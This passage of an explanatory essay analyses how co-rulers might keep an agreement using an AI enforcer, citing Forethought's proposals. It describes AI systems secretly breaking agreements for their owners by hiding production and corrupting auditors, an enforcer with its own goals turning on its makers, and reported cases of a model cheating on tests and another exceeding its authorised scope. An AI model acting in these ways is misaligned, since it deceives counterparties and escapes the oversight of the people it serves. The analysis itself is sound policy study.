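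To give up 95 per cent of their forces this way, they would need 6 rounds in the first case and 74 in the second. Hidden reserves would become more dangerous with each round. When each ruler is supposed to have only 5 per cent of his original forces left, one who has secretly kept another 5 per cent is twice as strong as his colleague. With d at 0.2, attacking is then worth 0.53 to him, more than the 0.5 he gets from peace. An enforcer that needs only a small part of each ruler's forces avoids most of this danger.

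Robots might shorten the time it takes to transfer control of an army. The rulers could change whom their robots obey at an agreed second, whereas human regiments would need weeks to accept a new commander and might refuse. But everyone would then depend on a transfer that nobody had ever tried with real armies, and a ruler could have left himself a way to take his robots back.

Announcing when the enforcer will start creates the same problem as announcing an audit. A ruler who expects 0.56 from a surprise attack today, and knows the enforcer will soon hold him to 0.5, should attack before it starts. A ruler who expects to become unbeatable next year has reason to delay the start, and will keep finding faults in the enforcer's design to do so.

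### Disputes over what the agreement means

Suppose the rulers agree to cap the computing power each uses for training, and A's system then finds a way to improve itself during ordinary use. B says this counts as training. Whoever settles the question may decide which ruler becomes stronger.

Forethought proposes restarting several copies of the original AI system, explaining the dispute to each in a different way, and having them compare their conclusions. If the answer depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, that would suggest something irrelevant was influencing the judgement. If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could choose an option that was poor but not catastrophic.

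This seems better than leaving the decision to one of the rulers. But each ruler would have his own powerful AI systems looking for the summary most likely to persuade the judge. The rulers could require equal access to any system that argued a case, though that would be hard to check. They could also agree that the judge should read unclear terms in whichever way restricts their machines more. That would settle the dispute about training, but not one over who owns a power station, where any restriction on one ruler benefits the other.

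An extreme option is to stop technological progress, so that no new questions come up. Forethought mentions this as something a very cautious institution could do. For co-rulers, it would also stop new technology from shifting power between them. But stopping would be very dangerous for them if a foreign rival kept going.

### Systems that ignore the agreement

An agreement is worth little if the rulers' own AI systems will work around it. Suppose A promises B 40 per cent of what his factories earn, but A's system aims only to make A rich. Without any order from A, it might move production to a company that B doesn't know about, pay the profits directly to A, and corrupt whoever checks the accounts. B can foresee this, so he won't accept the promise. A system that breaks rules for its owner therefore makes other rulers less willing to make agreements with him.

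The remedy is to build AI systems that will refuse to break the law or an agreement even when their owners would benefit, and to let a neutral inspector confirm that they will. States and companies could use existing law as the standard. No law binds co-rulers, so their systems would have to treat the agreement itself as law. Each ruler would also have to give up his systems' absolute obedience, which had made him independent of soldiers and officials.

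The enforcer might also disobey the agreement. If its real goal is something other than enforcing it, the rulers will have armed a rival to all of them. Forethought thinks that if nobody solves the alignment problem, AI systems with their own goals will probably end up in charge.

How much of this risk the rulers should accept depends on how likely they are to fight without an enforcer and how much they would lose by fighting. Suppose two equal rulers are certain to fight without an enforcer, and would lose everything if it turned on them. They do better with the enforcer as long as the chance of it turning on them is below d. If they have only a one in four chance of fighting, the limit falls to d/4, which is 5 per cent when d is 0.2 and 0.5 per cent when d is 0.02. Rulers who would lose little by fighting therefore need a very reliable enforcer, even though they may have the most trouble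 keeping the peace without one.

Nobody has shown that current systems are that reliable, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a reason to doubt it. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also reported reduced monitorability that month, meaning that it was harder for overseers to predict a model's actions from its reasoning. Developers may well fix these faults. But an enforcer that still had them could attack a ruler who had kept to the agreement, and the other rulers would have to decide quickly whether he had broken it.
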